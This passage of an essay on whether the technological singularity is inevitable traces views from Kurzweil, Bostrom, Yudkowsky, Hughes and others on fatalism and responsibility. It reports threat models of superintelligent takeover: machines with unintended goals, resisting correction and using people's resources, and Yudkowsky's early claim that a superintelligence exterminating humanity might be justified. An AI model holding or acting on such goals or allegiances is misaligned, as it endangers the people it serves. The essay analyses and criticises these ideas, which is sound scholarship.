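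Yudkowsky was more careful two years later in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which defines the singularity as a natural event that comes about because people make it happen. If something is fated to happen whatever people do, he wrote, "then that's destiny", and he wanted singularitarians to keep such beliefs out of their work. He still thought that if humanity survived another thousand years, somebody would eventually build an AI or enhance a human brain, whatever safeguards were in place. In his view, the real choice was whether a superintelligence or a superweapon came first.

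"Sooner or later" arguments are persuasive because small chances add up. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone builds a superintelligence, the chance that it happens within a century is 63 per cent, and within a thousand years it is over 99.99 per cent. But this assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If it starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a fiftieth every year, as governments get better at enforcing a ban, the chance that anyone ever succeeds is only about 39 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason to think that safeguards would not keep lowering the yearly chance, and he had one, which is that knowledge and computers improve too. But whether they improve faster than safeguards depends on politics and engineering, and can't be inferred from the life cycle of species.

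### Would a more intelligent being be a better one?

Kurzweil told More that a good outcome was something to strive for. In *The Six Epochs*, he describes the singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and adds that it will also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written".

Smart is more confident. He believes that as networks of intelligent beings become more complex, they become more ethical, and that postbiological life will be kinder and more self-restrained than people could ever be. His evidence is mostly historical, drawing on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that people have become less violent, and the historian Rutger Bregman, who argues that they are better than we tend to think. He admits that there is little science to prove or disprove his belief.

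A reader objected that climate change might end this progress, and that Western civilisation had needed more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that a particular set of organisations and priorities had fallen, but that the network as a whole had not fallen far. If even the collapse of the Western Roman Empire doesn't count as a setback, it is hard to think of anything short of extinction that would. His evidence also comes entirely from human beings, who already have a capacity for sympathy that institutions can build on, and a machine might not have that capacity.

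The question already had practical consequences in 2010, when Smart attended a debate about sending messages to other civilisations. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev had been sending greetings to nearby stars since 1999 without asking anyone's permission. He believed that anybody able to receive them would be both more advanced than us and morally better. The writer David Brin wanted an international discussion first. Caution was unnecessary if Zaitsev was right about the link between intelligence and goodness, but otherwise he was taking a risk on behalf of everyone on Earth.

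In 1998, Yudkowsky was prepared to take a similar risk with AI. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Questions about what is good have true answers.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding them.
3. Having found them, it would be more likely to act on them.
4. So whatever a superintelligence did would probably be right.

He accepted the implication that if superintelligences exterminated humanity, they would have reasons so good that their victims would agree if they could understand them. He declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He also thought it dangerous for an AI's makers to choose its goals, because those goals could be misread, and he wanted to guide it only with truthful logic. But he noted that if morality was not a matter of truth, he "could be suicidally wrong".

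The third step is the weak one even if morality is a matter of truth. A con artist may understand that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. A chess program that somehow learned all the truths of ethics would still play to win, unless someone had built it to act on them.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom made this objection in the same symposium. He wrote that it was a mistake to think any sufficiently intelligent being would revolt against its goals and adopt worthier ones. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

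He called his conclusion the track hypothesis. A superintelligence will have whatever values its makers give it, unless they make a serious mistake. It won't change its most basic values, and it will have enough power to reshape the world to suit them. So the future contains a limited number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that is best according to a particular value. Once events are on a track, they "inexorably approach" its end. For instance, if the first superintelligence values pleasure above all, it will gradually arrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible.

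For Kurzweil, much is still undecided after the singularity arrives, but on Bostrom's hypothesis the outcome is mostly settled by then. The end state becomes inevitable only once somebody has built the machine, and until then people can affect it by influencing what the machine will value. Bostrom therefore objected to Vinge's opaque wall on practical grounds, because if nobody could foresee anything beyond it, nobody would have a reason to try to make the future go well.

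The hypothesis assumes that one set of values will prevail. If many superintelligences with different values compete or bargain, they may produce a result that none of them would have chosen. Bostrom suspected this wouldn't happen, but gave no argument. He also expected that superintelligences would normally have their makers' values, and treated unintended values as a possible accident. That looks optimistic today, because companies train their models by rewarding behaviour and can't write values directly into them.

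### When the future arrives and goes wrong

Bostrom soon paid more attention to accidents. In an essay he circulated in 2001 and published in 2002, he defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He sorted these risks into four groups and named them after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

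| Group | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | A sudden disaster kills everyone | A badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunches | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress |
| Shrieks | Some become posthuman, but in a form that realises very little of what is desirable | One uploaded mind improves itself and takes over |
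| Whimpers | Posthuman civilisation develops, then slowly loses what made it valuable | Competition wears away people's core values |

Of Bostrom's four kinds of existential catastrophe, only a crunch requires that the posthuman future fail to arrive. In a shriek or a whimper it arrives but goes wrong, and a superintelligence might cause a bang, or sudden extinction. Someone could therefore accept every premise of the evolutionary argument and still expect a catastrophe. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 per cent, though this was a personal judgement that he didn't support with a calculation.

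Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution could eliminate what people value, which is a problem for anyone who trusts it to lead to a good end. Humans enjoy music, jokes and friendship, perhaps because these once helped their ancestors attract mates or allies. Uploaded minds that copied themselves to do paid work might do better without such pleasures, and those that gave them up would multiply fastest. Evolution would still have a direction and complexity would still increase, but eventually there might be nobody left who enjoyed any of it. He thought people could prevent this only by coordinating to control their own evolution.

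The movement's official statements came to reflect this concern. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association) adopted a new version of the Transhumanist Declaration. Hughes, who voted for it, quotes the passages that changed.

| | 1998 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bans** | Openness to new technology gives people "a better chance" of benefiting from it than bans do | No such sentence; people should deliberate about how to reduce risks and speed up benefits |
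| **Dangers** | It would be tragic to lose the benefits through "technophobia", and also tragic if intelligent life died out | Humanity faces "serious risks", and some realistic scenarios would destroy most of what people value |
| **Progress** | Plans must allow for "dramatic technological progress" | "Although all progress is change, not all change is progress" |
| **Priorities** | None in this passage | Reducing existential risks, along with protecting health and relieving suffering, is urgent and needs heavy funding |

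The 1998 version already mentioned extinction, where it balanced a warning about prohibition, but the 2009 board made preventing it a priority. Neither version calls the posthuman future inevitable. Hughes still found many transhumanists who believed it was, and Verdoux had criticised them for this only months earlier.

### From trusting the machine to fearing it

Yudkowsky changed his mind more than anyone else in the dispute. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this "probably true", but no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness or love to human beings. He had begun to work on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of designing a benevolent machine. He also considered a future in which superintelligences had no reason to be fond of people and broke them up "into spare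 atoms", and he suggested that the superintelligences might be right even then.

He later gave up that consolation. In a 2008 blog post called *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described realising that his early plans could have destroyed the world if they had worked. By then he agreed with Bostrom that a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals that had no moral worth. He now thought that people had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe before they built one, and that greater intelligence would not solve the problem for them.

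His conclusion in 2025 was close to the reverse of his conclusion in 1998. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. Developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want. They don't choose its goals and can't yet read them.
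2. Many different goals would produce good behaviour in training, so the AI will probably end up with goals that its developers didn't intend.
3. A superintelligence could achieve nearly all such goals better by using the resources that people need to live.
4. It would be able to do so, and people wouldn't get a second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second step with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet, energy-rich food helped them to do so. Their descendants now invent calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Kurzweil saw evolution as a process that leads to ever greater intelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares see one that produced an intelligent species whose aim is not to pass on its genes.

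It is hard to be nearly certain of an argument with four steps. If each step is 95 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 81 per cent likely. For the conclusion to be more than 95 per cent likely, each step must be almost 99 per cent likely. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. Kurzweil used the behaviour of a gas to make the same point about technological progress. Such predictions work for ice and gases because physicists have tested the laws involved many times, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.

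The analogy with evolution is also imperfect because AI developers can at least try to inspect a system and correct unwanted desires, which natural selection couldn't do with brains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correction that works on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to resist it. This is a serious reason for concern, but it is better evidence of high risk than of near certainty.

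Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares are not determinists about the singularity. They claim that the outcome is all but inevitable if a certain condition is met, but deny that the condition has to be met. They want governments to agree by treaty to stop the race and to monitor any large collection of advanced chips, perhaps any with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They point out that many people after 1945 expected a nuclear war between the great powers, but that leaders who understood what it would mean have so far avoided one.

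The condition also covers only present methods, so a superintelligence built in a much better understood way might be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think finding such a way would take far longer than the companies intend to wait. One approach they favour in the meantime is to make people more intelligent, so they have a better chance of solving the problem. Vinge listed the same step in 1993 as one of his four routes to the singularity.

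## Fatalism, responsibility and the duty to act

Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for a treaty because they think people can still refuse to build a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks it is coming regardless has less reason to join them. Many transhumanists have objected to talk of inevitability on practical grounds like these:

1. People who believe that an outcome is inevitable do less to influence it.
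2. Their efforts would have made a good future more likely.
3. So the belief makes a good future less likely.

This complaint is about a belief's effects, and a true belief could have these effects. A doctor who tells a patient that a disease is incurable may be right even if the patient then gives up exercise and dies sooner than necessary.

But if the belief is true, it can do only limited harm. If the singularity will arrive whatever anyone does, passive people can't be to blame for whether it arrives. They can do harm only by neglecting something that is still open, such as how safe the machines are or who benefits from them. A true belief in the singularity's arrival is therefore harmful mainly when people wrongly conclude that everything else is settled too. The patient makes the same mistake by treating an incurable disease as if it also fixed the date of death. In such cases it is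 enough to correct the conclusion, without denying the belief.

### Waiting for it to happen

Anders Sandberg gave an early version of the objection, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 symposium. Sandberg thought the transcension, the unknowable kind of singularity on his list, was the most dangerous kind because it was so overwhelming. People tended to end discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything beyond it, much as a religious believer might appeal to the will of God. They also felt helpless because it seemed all-powerful and inevitable. Broderick added that people who put off thinking about the singularity because it seemed too frightening or silly would lose their chance to guide it.

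People stop discussing the future because they think it is unpredictable, and they feel helpless because they think it is inevitable. Someone who thought the singularity was easy to prevent might still see no point in preparing for it if nobody could know which preparations would help.

Four years later, in his dialogue with Kurzweil, Max More called the people who worried him "Passive Singularitarians". He had noticed a "distressing number" of advocates of longer life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they hoped medicine would cure ageing before they died. He didn't think the idea of a singularity required this behaviour, but he expected it to attract people who wanted to be saved, especially if it was given a date and looked like the inevitable result of other people's work. The only benefit he saw in passive belief was that it might replace older beliefs that were even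 less reasonable.

More's example shows how badly the passive believer reasons. If a cure for ageing is certain to arrive in 2045, someone who was 40 in 2002 has to live to 83 to use it. Exercise is then worth far more than it would be without the cure, because a few extra years of ordinary life could lead to centuries. Kurzweil, who was as sure of the future as anyone, drew this conclusion himself. In 2004 he published a health book with the doctor Terry Grossman, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and at one time he took around 200 dietary supplements a day.

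More offered no figures, and his observation doesn't show that the belief caused the behaviour. People who already disliked exercise may have welcomed the belief as an excuse.

Kurzweil told More that he shared his "antipathy toward passive singularitarianism". He warned that technology could do harm as well as good, so the surge might go badly wrong, and said it was necessary to "keep our eye on the ethical ball". In the same reply he said that halting the process was essentially impossible. The two statements are consistent, because people could affect how the surge turned out even if they could not stop it. But Kurzweil agreed with only half of More's complaint, since More wanted people to feel responsible for whether the posthuman future came at all.

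### "A man with an idea"

Yudkowsky tried to solve the problem by building action into the meaning of the word "singularitarian". Under Mark Plus's definition, a singularitarian only had to advocate the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky required singularitarians to act to make one more likely. He suggested a rough scale on which someone who helped when an opportunity came along was 25 per cent of the way there, someone who looked for opportunities was at 50 per cent, and someone who planned and created them was at 80 per cent. He admitted that for the time being many people's activism might consist of "waiting for something to do".

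The definition included three other principles. One concerned which singularity a person believed in. Another, "Ultratechnology", contrasted the singularity with destiny. Yudkowsky explained that pressing a button is using technology and chanting a spell is using magic, and that the singularity was something "really cool" that happens when people press a button. "Globalism" required singularitarians to accept the same fate as everyone else, so someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

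By this definition, a singularitarian can't be passive, but changing a definition doesn't make anyone act. In 2000 the activists wanted to bring the singularity about, and Yudkowsky later came to regard his own early plans as dangerous. Passive believers would have done less damage. A duty to act is therefore of little use without some idea of which actions help.

Yudkowsky applied his standard to Kurzweil in June 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested on a mailing list that Kurzweil helped people understand the singularity partly because he hoped to nudge it in a better direction. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that Kurzweil wanted only to predict it, and that whenever they had talked, Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

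Yudkowsky thought the trouble lay in Kurzweil's aim, which was to prove that a good singularity will happen. If a research project would make a good singularity more likely, then that outcome is less likely without the project, and so it isn't guaranteed. Anything useful that a person could do therefore counts against the proof, and Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil left such things out for this reason. He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and contrasted him with the singularitarians, who had a cause.

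Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil's model also left out the machines' efforts. At a conference, he had asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found this bizarre, since it implied that superhuman minds would merely keep progress on the curve that human engineers had set.

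The charge describes well how Kurzweil argued about the singularity's arrival. But forecasting a total doesn't imply that the people who contribute to it are unnecessary. A demographer can predict next year's births quite accurately without supposing that they will happen regardless of what people do. Kurzweil's curve includes the work of all the engineers, and it implies only that no particular engineer matters much to the date.

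Kurzweil did try to influence how dangerous technologies developed, though his clearest attempt came later. In 2005 he and Bill Joy, who had disagreed about whether to give up whole fields of research, jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They feared that terrorists would use it as a recipe. They asked scientific organisations to agree internationally to limit such publications, and called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against new viruses. (Within about a year, American government scientists had used the published genome to develop a vaccine, so the decision was harder than the statement suggested.)

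In the 2002 post, Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if Kurzweil urged students to enter relevant professions or gave some money to brain modelling. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched Singularity University, which came fairly close to meeting the first condition. But its students were mostly entrepreneurs who hoped to build companies, and it was not an attempt to make superintelligence safe.

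Kurzweil's account of the singularity's arrival does leave individuals little to do, so the charge of fatalism is fair there, but it is mostly unfair to his account of the outcome. The charge still has some force because he gives readers a great deal of evidence that the singularity will come and much less guidance on how to make it go well.

### Four millennial biases

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), James Hughes argued that believers and activists were both repeating a very old pattern called millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but Hughes found the same expectation among Buddhists, Muslims and revolutionary socialists.

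Christian millennialists disagree about whether people can help bring about the millennium. Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse until Christ returns, and they generally believe nobody can affect when that happens, so the best they can do is save as many souls as possible. Postmillennialists believe people have to establish a Christian society themselves, and this belief inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Marxists divided in a similar way. Some thought capitalism would produce a revolution more or less by itself and revolutionaries only had to explain this to the workers. Leninists also considered the direction of history assured, but thought the revolution could take centuries without a party to lead it.

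These cases count against the first premise of the passivity objection. Lenin's followers were confident about where history was going, and few groups have done more to change its course. Confidence about an outcome makes people passive when they also think it will happen without their help.

Hughes used this history to identify four biases to watch for. In 2010 he returned to the subject and said whom he had in mind.

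| Bias | What people believe | Whom Hughes accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | History is bound to end well | Kurzweil |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | History is bound to end in catastrophe | Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher certain that AI will eventually cause "mega-deaths" |
| Fatalism | Nothing people do will affect the result | Kurzweil and de Garis |
| Messianism | One person, group or project will save everyone | Some followers of the Singularity Institute |

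Two years later, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) extended the last accusation to the institute itself. He described its work on friendly AI as a form of magical thinking, an attempt to build "a literal deus ex machina". Yudkowsky, who had criticised Kurzweil for leaving people nothing to do, was now criticised himself for expecting a small group to do all the work.

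Hughes's alternative was ordinary politics. He thought all four biases led people to underestimate what they could achieve by persuading the public and changing government policy. Nobody needs a government to direct the singularity if it will come by itself or if a small team of programmers will decide how it turns out, and he suspected this was one reason the idea appealed to libertarians. He also warned that people who considered politics too slow might come to accept authoritarian leaders or violence. The passivity objection leaves out this danger because it is only about the risk of inaction.

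He did not claim that fitting the pattern makes a belief false. A realistic assessment may justify great optimism or great pessimism, and he considered the fear of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 entirely warranted. Fatalism is sometimes correct too, since humanity could do nothing if radiation from a nearby collision of two neutron stars reached Earth. The four biases are therefore a good reason to recheck a belief, but the check has to rely on evidence about the world.

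The charge of messianism holds up only in part. It was reasonable to doubt that one small institute would save humanity, and Yudkowsky no longer expects it to. But the problem he worked on doesn't look magical any more, since all the leading AI companies now employ people to work on it. He has also proposed a treaty, which is the sort of collective action that Hughes accused millennialists of neglecting.

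Hughes's own example of useful anxiety was the millennium bug. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and by the late 1990s many people feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and shut down power stations. Companies and governments trained hundreds of thousands of engineers to rewrite old software and spent hundreds of billions of dollars. 1 January 2000 passed with hardly any trouble. Experts still disagree about how much of the work was necessary, and countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. People worked hard because the date was certain to arrive but its consequences could still be changed.

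Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, translated the four biases into religious terms for his fellow Mormons, many of whom were tempted to think that the disasters in prophecy were bound to happen. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, answered that scripture gives grounds for reading such prophecies as warnings, which encourage people to prevent what they describe. In the Book of Jonah, for example, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. Such a warning works only if the people who hear it think they can do something about it.

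### Who benefits from the story

The rhetorician Dale Carrico focused more on whom the belief served than on how it affected believers. In an essay that Hughes's institute published in 2005, he contrasted people who "profess to believe in progress" with people who work to achieve it. He argued that those who think of progress as a natural force tend to be the ones already doing well, and that the story lets them ignore how much they owe to luck and excuse what they do to stay in power. It also makes it hard for them to imagine that their success could end. His examples included the champions of the British Empire and futurists who made vague claims about accelerating technology.

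This differs from More's complaint about passivity, because the powerful people in Carrico's essay are busy, and the story discourages everyone else from interfering with them.

On his blog, in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), Carrico made fun of a prediction from Henry Ford's 1929 book. Ford wrote that machines such as the aeroplane and the radio would unite humanity in a "United States of the World", and added, "Ultimately it will surely come!" Carrico pointed out how easily such writers slide from "soon" to "surely". The Second World War began ten years after Ford's book, and both sides used aeroplanes and radio to fight it. One failed prediction proves little about others, but "ultimately" is convenient for forecasters because no date can ever show that they were wrong.

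In an interview for Singularity Weblog, *Jamais Cascio on Singularity 1 on 1*, the futurist Jamais Cascio was upset that the usual descriptions of the singularity gave people so little agency and assumed the machines would be perfect. "If I can't dance", he said, he didn't want to be part of the singularity. He was adapting a remark about revolution usually attributed to the anarchist Emma Goldman. The joke suggests that if people value having a say in their own future, a singularity that simply happened to them would lack something, however pleasant it was.

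A blog post in The New Atlantis, a journal that often criticises transhumanism, welcomed Hughes's middle course between utopia and doom but pointed out that he hadn't explained why fatalism was so common among transhumanists. The post attributed it to their defining progress almost entirely as the removal of limits. Max More, for example, had called for the removal of "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits". Someone who wants only fewer limits has no particular destination, so the only question left is how many limits technology will remove and how soon. The post recommended literature and the arts as a way to learn what a good life contains.

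This explanation fits some of the evidence. It is hard to steer without knowing where to go, and the passage of the 2009 Transhumanist Declaration quoted in the post calls for careful deliberation without saying much about what people should want. But the definition is an awkward example for the post to use, because More, who wrote it, was also the transhumanist who most firmly denied that progress was inevitable. A negative goal can also demand a lot of work. Doctors spend their careers removing diseases, and few of them believe diseases will go away by themselves or feel obliged to tell patients what to do with their health.

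### Acting without knowing

Later writers mostly stopped trying to prove that the singularity was avoidable and asked what people should do without knowing whether it was. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016) refused the label partly because people associated it with fatalism. Cannon accepted that large trends might overwhelm individual choices, but was confident that nobody knew this for certain. Since beliefs affect behaviour, Cannon argued, it might be "practically essential" to believe that people can make a difference.

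The argument works better if it claims that people might affect the outcome than if it claims that they can. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that nothing people do will affect how the singularity turns out. Suppose also that, if this is wrong, a safety programme would raise humanity's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is then half a percentage point, which in a population of about 8.3 billion is equivalent to saving some 40 million lives. Even someone 99.9 per cent sure of fatalism would expect the programme to save about 400,000. Being nearly certain of fatalism therefore does not excuse inaction when so much is at stake, and accepting this does not require a hopeful belief.

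The calculation assumes that the programme helps. If it is just as likely to lower the chance of survival by 5 points as to raise it by 5, the expected benefit is zero. Yudkowsky's early career shows that this possibility is real. The calculation also applies to the programme as a whole. Each person's share of the responsibility depends on what that person can influence, and the head of an AI company can influence far more than most people can.

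Cannon's other reasons were that some singularitarians considered the singularity purely good, that some didn't care whether humans had a place in it, and that the word was cumbersome. He thought a singularity might itself be a kind of failure, because people would have lost the ability to stay "in the driver's seat".

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, calls himself a singularitarian, but he means something different by the word than Yudkowsky did in 2000. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as a person, is possible and could arrive within a few decades, though nobody can be sure of the date. He thinks AGI would be very hard to control and that the result could be dreadful or wonderful. A singularitarian in Wood's sense doesn't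 have to want AGI or try to hasten it.

He illustrates the uncertainty about dates with Lord Kelvin, one of the greatest physicists of the nineteenth century. In April 1902 a reporter asked Kelvin whether an airship could ever cross the Atlantic, and he answered that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would ever be a practical success. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919. The story is relevant to passivity because someone who is sure that AGI is impossible, or a century away, has at least as good an excuse for doing nothing as someone who is sure that it's inevitable.

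Wood also argues that the time to prevent harm is before AGI exists. He thinks films in which a few resistance fighters defeat the machines are misleading, because by then it would be too late. On this view, people have to act before an unknown date, so they can't safely wait until the danger is obvious. The "few decades" he allowed looks generous as of late 2026, now that AI systems do a growing share of the leading companies' own research.

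### Does the talk change what people do?

Most of these writers simply assert that belief in inevitability makes people passive. Some of the best evidence concerns a related belief, that the world is going to end. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked people in North America how they thought this would happen and compared the answers with their views on global threats. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) lists artificial intelligence among those threats. People who blamed humans for the coming end tended to support strong measures. According to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who believed divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

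This fits the history of the millennialists. Expecting the end of the world didn't by itself make people indifferent, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that the study challenges the earlier view that such believers just care less about the future. It also mattered who they thought was in control. If the same holds for technology, people who see AI as the work of companies and governments should be more willing to support rules for it than people who see it as a force of nature. But the study found only a correlation, and the two groups probably differed in many other ways, including religion and politics.

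An older survey is often quoted to show that gloomy predictions make people selfish. Steven Pinker cited the survey, conducted in four English-speaking countries in 2013, in *Enlightenment Now*. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future "looks grim so we have to focus on looking after ourselves". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage and calls its talk of a "drumbeat of doom" misleading. Another reason for caution is that nearly 80 per cent of all respondents agreed that people must transform their way of life to create a better future. Many evidently agreed with both statements, which are compatible because people can look after their families and also support collective action.

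Experiments could show whether the belief causes the behaviour, but the closest ones haven't settled the question. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who had read a passage denying free will cheated more on a test. Other researchers repeated the experiment with more people and found little or no effect. A few paragraphs about determinism may be too weak to change anyone's behaviour, so we can't infer from these results what twenty years of reading about the singularity would do.

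*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines how three influential groups talk about AI. It analyses one text each from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as discrimination and exploitation. It concludes that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the group's own remedy. MIRI proposes a worldwide halt, Andreessen free markets, and DAIR a transfer of power to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that this narrows the options that governments consider.

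Oldenburg and Papyshev use "deterministic" too loosely. They call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's account "explicitly fatalistic", although the institute asks governments to build an international off switch. "The bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it" is a reason to repair the bridge, whereas a fatalist would say only that the bridge will collapse. Their point about narrowing is better, since people may stop looking for other remedies when a group presents its own as the only alternative to disaster. But three texts can't show that this has happened, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

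They also cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that they must therefore take the lead. Their plans differed according to each country's politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach thought the promises could become self-reinforcing, because governments that invest heavily want returns and have to deliver what they announced.

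The governments that called AI inevitable spent money on it instead of waiting for it, which is almost the opposite of what More feared. The belief seems to have made them passive about only one decision, whether to have the technology at all. DAIR's statement, by contrast, treats refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice.

It is still hard to say how much talk of inevitability contributed. A government that wants AI for its economy or its army has good reason to call it inevitable, since that spares it from defending the choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved, which might reveal whether the idea persuaded them or only helped them justify what they already wanted.
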